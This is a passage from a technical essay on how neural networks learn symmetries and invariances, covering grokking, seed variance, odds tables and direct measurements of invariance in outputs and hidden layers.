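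A network can also learn a symmetry so early that every point on the learning curve comes after the change. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, rotated a molecule at random, ran the network, and rotated the answer back. A perfectly equivariant network gives the same answer every time. For squared error, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

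loss = error of the average answer + spread of the answers around their average

The second part, divided by the total, is the share of the loss that comes from imperfect symmetry. For EScAIP, this share fell to 0.1% within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, whether the training set had 500 molecules or 950,000. It reached that level a quarter of the way through the first pass over the large set and during the fourth pass over the small one. A learning curve between those sizes cannot show a drop caused by learning the symmetry, because the network learns it at every size.

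Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to an easier optimisation problem, since the symmetry part of the loss was much smoother than the rest. The best defence of the inference is that training rotated every molecule at random, so even 500 molecules supplied thousands of orientations. The network never had to infer how a rotated molecule behaves. The result therefore counts against the inference for networks trained with augmentation, but not for networks that have to extend a symmetry to unseen cases.

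Some symmetry learning is abrupt, as the defender expects. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a quantity that stays the same when a molecule is rotated but changes sign when it is mirrored. The data were 1,000 slightly distorted copies of one small molecule. The error stayed flat for about 120 passes through the data, then fell steeply as features with the required mirror behaviour appeared in the hidden layers. Training and validation error fell together, so the network had not memorised its examples first. The drop also occurred over training time, at a single training-set size.

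The strongest objection comes from an invariance that networks learn gradually as n grows. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, deformed pictures smoothly, moving the pixels by about one pixel's width, and compared the effect with that of random noise of the same overall size:

R = ⟨‖f(deformed x) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + noise) − f(x)‖²⟩

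Here f is the network's output, and the brackets mean a typical value over pictures and deformations. R is near 1 if a deformation changes the output as much as noise does, and near 0 if deformations barely change the output.

Before training, R was close to 1. For modern convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, R began to fall at about 1,000 training images and then fell steadily. For one standard residual network, it fell roughly as 1/n over part of the range. Across 15 network designs trained on the full dataset, test error was close to 0.2·√R, or about 6% at R = 0.1 and 2% at R = 0.01.

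If both relations held for the same network, its error would fall as 1/√n, an ordinary power law, even though the network was becoming more invariant the whole time. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the first relation comes from changing n and the second from changing the design.

Petrini and colleagues also explain the gradual change with a simple model. When the label depends on only one direction in the input space, training turns the weights towards that direction. Sampling noise leaves the weights with a component along the irrelevant directions, and this component shrinks as 1/√n. R depends on its square, so R shrinks as 1/n.

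R is a ratio, however, and it fell partly because networks grew more sensitive to noise. In absolute terms, sensitivity to deformations rose with n in some cases and fell in others. The defender can also object that smooth deformation is at best an approximate invariance, whereas the argument concerns exact ones. But restricting the argument to exact invariances would exclude nearly every network trained on real data. An exact invariance doesn't guarantee a sudden change either. In the random hierarchy model, synonyms are exactly interchangeable, yet the fall in sensitivity to them spanned the same wide factor of n at every problem size.

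### Averages and missing sizes

Even if a network learns each invariance suddenly, its average error can follow a smooth power law, as in the sum-of-steps theories. Someone defending the view that invariances are learned suddenly can reasonably ask for a separate curve for each one, but this requires knowing what the invariances are.

Averaging over runs has a similar effect. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to count or add, using hundreds of random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training). They then tested the models on longer sequences than those used in training. As model size grew, performance jumped suddenly for some seeds and improved almost linearly for others. The most common outcome changed from failure to success at one model size, while the average over seeds rose gradually.

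Zhao and colleagues found the same split when they varied the data. They reset the final layers of a language model with half a billion weights and trained it further on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, the runs formed two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored about 25% or higher. The two groups at 10% remained distinct when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. Plotting individual runs would answer the objection about averages, but with only one run per size, the result would depend heavily on luck.

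A transition may be missing because the training sets tested were too small. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10. None of ten runs generalised when trained on about 8% of all possible inputs, but the same network learned the task almost perfectly when trained on 40%. The failures at 8% therefore did not show that the network was unable to learn the rule.

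The training set sizes tested may also be too far apart to show a transition. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves on 265 tabular datasets, increasing the training set size by about 9% at each step, compared with about 41% in an earlier version of the collection. About 14% of the curves significantly broke the expected pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns, almost twice the previous estimate. Some showed sudden improvements, and Yan and colleagues knew of no earlier examples of this on real datasets.

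Most of the learners in the collection were not deep networks, and many of the irregular curves had bumps where more data increased the error. A plateau followed by a drop also counts as irregular, because the plateau lies above the straight line between an earlier and a later point, but so does any flat start, even one that ends gradually. The collection is therefore a good reason to use more closely spaced measurements, but weak evidence about how often deep networks improve suddenly.

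Some evidence supports the premise that no drop occurs on larger tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. But more data shortens the delay before generalisation, so a large dataset might remove the delay without preventing the network from learning the invariance.

### How small a drop can be

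If a missing invariance accounts for 5% of a network's error and the network learns it all at once, the learning curve drops by 5%, provided nothing else changes. Such a small share is realistic. In a network that Shen and colleagues trained to remove noise from three-dimensional images of molecules, imperfect symmetry caused 80% of the loss at the start, about 2% after the early training steps, and 5% to 10% after 50,000 steps. These shares may understate the value of a symmetry, because a network that starts with it can also use its examples more efficiently and improve its average answer.

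Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. The average error was therefore 5.58%, and a 5% drop in that error would be 0.28 points. With one run at each of two neighbouring training-set sizes, the difference in error has a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so a 0.28-point drop would be easy to miss. With ten runs at each size, the difference in average error has a standard deviation of 0.07 points, about a quarter of the drop. Drawing a new training subset for each run would add noise.

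Most of the variation in Jordan's long runs came from the test set having only 10,000 pictures, not from real differences between the networks. A larger test set would help almost as much as more runs. With only four passes of training, the variation was much larger, at 0.56 points.

The drop also has to stand out from ordinary improvement. At an exponent of 0.3, doubling the data lowers the error by 19%, or by 23% if the extra 5% drop falls within that doubling. If each step instead adds 9% more data, as in the tabular collection, the error falls by 2.6% in an ordinary step and by 7.4% in the step that contains the drop. Closer spacing therefore makes the drop much easier to recognise, if each point has enough runs.

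Ootani shows how unreliable a single run can be. Changing the number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, changed whether the network grokked for 49 of 300 seeds. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds. Neither change detectably affected the overall rate of grokking. Three striking effects that Ootani had seen in single runs disappeared with more seeds.

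Testing convincingly for a transition takes far more runs than measuring a normal learning curve. For modular addition alone, Bi and colleagues used 6,500 runs in their first sweep and another 3,300 near the boundary. Each of Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning curves is based on 42 runs.

### The odds after a missing jump

A missing jump can be evidence that a network has not learned an invariance, even when it isn't proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often networks that learn the invariance show a jump, and how often networks that don't learn it show one anyway.

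As a purely hypothetical case, suppose that jumps appear in 5% of networks that lack the invariance. If 40% of the networks that learn it show a jump, then 60% of them don't, compared with 95% of those that lack it. A missing jump therefore multiplies the odds that the network learned the invariance by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. The table starts from even odds:

| Networks that learn the invariance and show a jump | Missing jump multiplies the odds by | Probability after a missing jump | Observed jump multiplies the odds by | Probability after a jump |
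|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 49% | 2 | 67% |
| 40% | 0.63 | 39% | 8 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% | 16 | 94% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% | 19 | 95% |

The inference is strong only in the bottom row. Modular arithmetic well above its critical training-set size may be close to that case, since nearly every network that learns the rule improves suddenly at some point in training. Given the objections above, photographs and text seem to belong in a row nearer the top.

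Estimating the rate takes many runs. If four of ten networks known to have learned the invariance show a jump, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 17% to 69%, and the factor for a missing jump could be anything from 0.88 to 0.33. The factors from several networks can't simply be multiplied, because training-set sizes that are too far apart to reveal a jump in one network are probably too far apart for the others.

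### Jumps without the intended rule

A network can improve suddenly without learning the invariance, although the table assumes that this is rare. Even kernel regression, which never learns the rotation, can improve steeply as the angles between its examples shrink. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes behavioural grokking, in which the training curve shows the delayed rise, from true grokking, in which the network also forms the intended mechanism.

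They trained transformers that reuse the same layers on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The task was to combine two facts, as in finding the birth year of Barack's wife. The intended method was to identify the wife, then look up when she was born. The networks trained on all the facts individually, but 5% of the facts never appeared in the two-step training questions.

In the standard run, the network fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, its middle layers began to identify the intermediate person in questions about the reserved facts, but its answers became reliable only after a million steps. When He and colleagues added training questions that used each reserved fact in both the first and the second step, the same mechanism formed within 300,000 steps, without the long delay.

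When the added questions used the reserved facts only in the second step, the training curve still looked like grokking. But when the model answered correctly, He and colleagues could no longer find the intermediate person in its middle layers. They searched by converting each layer's activity into the entity it most resembled, which could miss a person stored in another form.

A further test supported their interpretation. They trained the networks further on 2,000 new facts together with some of the old material. Networks with the intended mechanism could immediately use a new fact in the first step of a question, though not in the second. The "fake grokked" network memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones. The experiments show that the two kinds of grokking do not always occur together, but they cover only one unusual design and a few ways of adding data,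 so they do not show how often one occurs without the other.

Networks that follow the same rule can also implement it differently. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that the learning rule, the procedure that updates the weights, affects how many neurons carry the solution, how well the network survives random deletion of neurons, and how quickly it adapts from addition to subtraction. Ootani's small transformer networks generalised without arranging the digits in the circle that researchers have found in larger networks trained on modular addition.

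### Measuring the change along an orbit

Measuring an invariance directly is usually easier than inferring it from a learning curve. The simplest method is to transform an input and record how much the output changes. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) measured the change in the logits, the change in the resulting probabilities, and the agreement between the pixels that most affected the answer before and after the transformation.

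The study compared networks with built-in invariance, networks trained with augmentation, and networks trained with an added penalty on changes in the logits. All had to recognise handwritten digits that had been rotated by quarter turns or shifted.

| Symmetry and method | Accuracy | Change in logits | Change in probabilities | Agreement of important pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns, built in | 94.6% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
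| Quarter turns, augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns, penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shifts, built in | 96.6% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts, augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Shifts, penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.95 |

The augmented networks were almost as accurate as those with built-in invariance, but they used different pixels at different angles. In effect, they had learned separate features for each orientation. Accuracy on transformed pictures therefore can't show whether a network processes them in the same way.

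The size of the logit change is hard to interpret on its own. Adding 10 to all nine logits would give a change of 450 on this measure without altering any probability. Networks with larger logits will also tend to score worse. A score of zero doesn't guarantee success either, because a network that always gives the same output also scores zero. Moskalev and colleagues found that the penalty made networks less sensitive to all changes in the input, which may explain their lower accuracy. Dividing the logit change by the effect of noise, as Petrini and colleagues did, or by the difference between unrelated inputs guards against being misled by large logits or general insensitivity.

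### Hidden layers

The same comparison inside a network can show where an invariance develops. *SEIS* (2026) scores each layer of a residual network trained on small photographs in 100 classes. The invariance score rose from about 0.11 in the early layers to 0.34 in the deepest, while the equivariance score fell with depth from about 0.95. Both settled early in training. Petrini and colleagues likewise found that R fell from layer to layer in trained networks, but was near 1 in every layer before training.

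Equivariance is harder to measure in hidden layers because nobody knows in advance how a layer's activity should change when the input is transformed. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) avoids specifying the change by measuring how much information a layer's response to an input gives about its response to the transformed copy. If each response fully determines the other, a fixed and reversible map connects them, as equivariance requires. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because any layer that preserves all the information in its input also meets it.

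Hidden layers can also be misleading about the output. In the network that removed noise from molecular images, Shen and colleagues compared the hidden activity for a rotated molecule with a rotated copy of the activity for the original. The similarity was about 0.6, no higher than the similarity between different molecules, although imperfect symmetry caused only a small share of the output loss.

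### Tests away from the training data

An invariance can hold on familiar inputs and fail on others. Moskalev and colleagues tested this by blending pictures of clothing into the digits in gradually increasing proportions. Invariance deteriorated rapidly in networks that had learned it through augmentation, even with a slight blend, but remained strong in networks with built-in invariance or the added penalty.

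A network can learn that a rotated digit keeps its label without learning that rotation doesn't matter. A learning curve measured on more digits cannot distinguish the two, however closely spaced its points are. Tests that leave out one angle of one class, as in the rotated-digit experiment, or introduce new facts, as He and colleagues did, can distinguish them because the training data do not supply the answer.

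These tests still need an accuracy score alongside the invariance score. With quarter turns, the networks trained with the penalty stayed invariant on the blended pictures but kept no more of their accuracy than the augmented networks.
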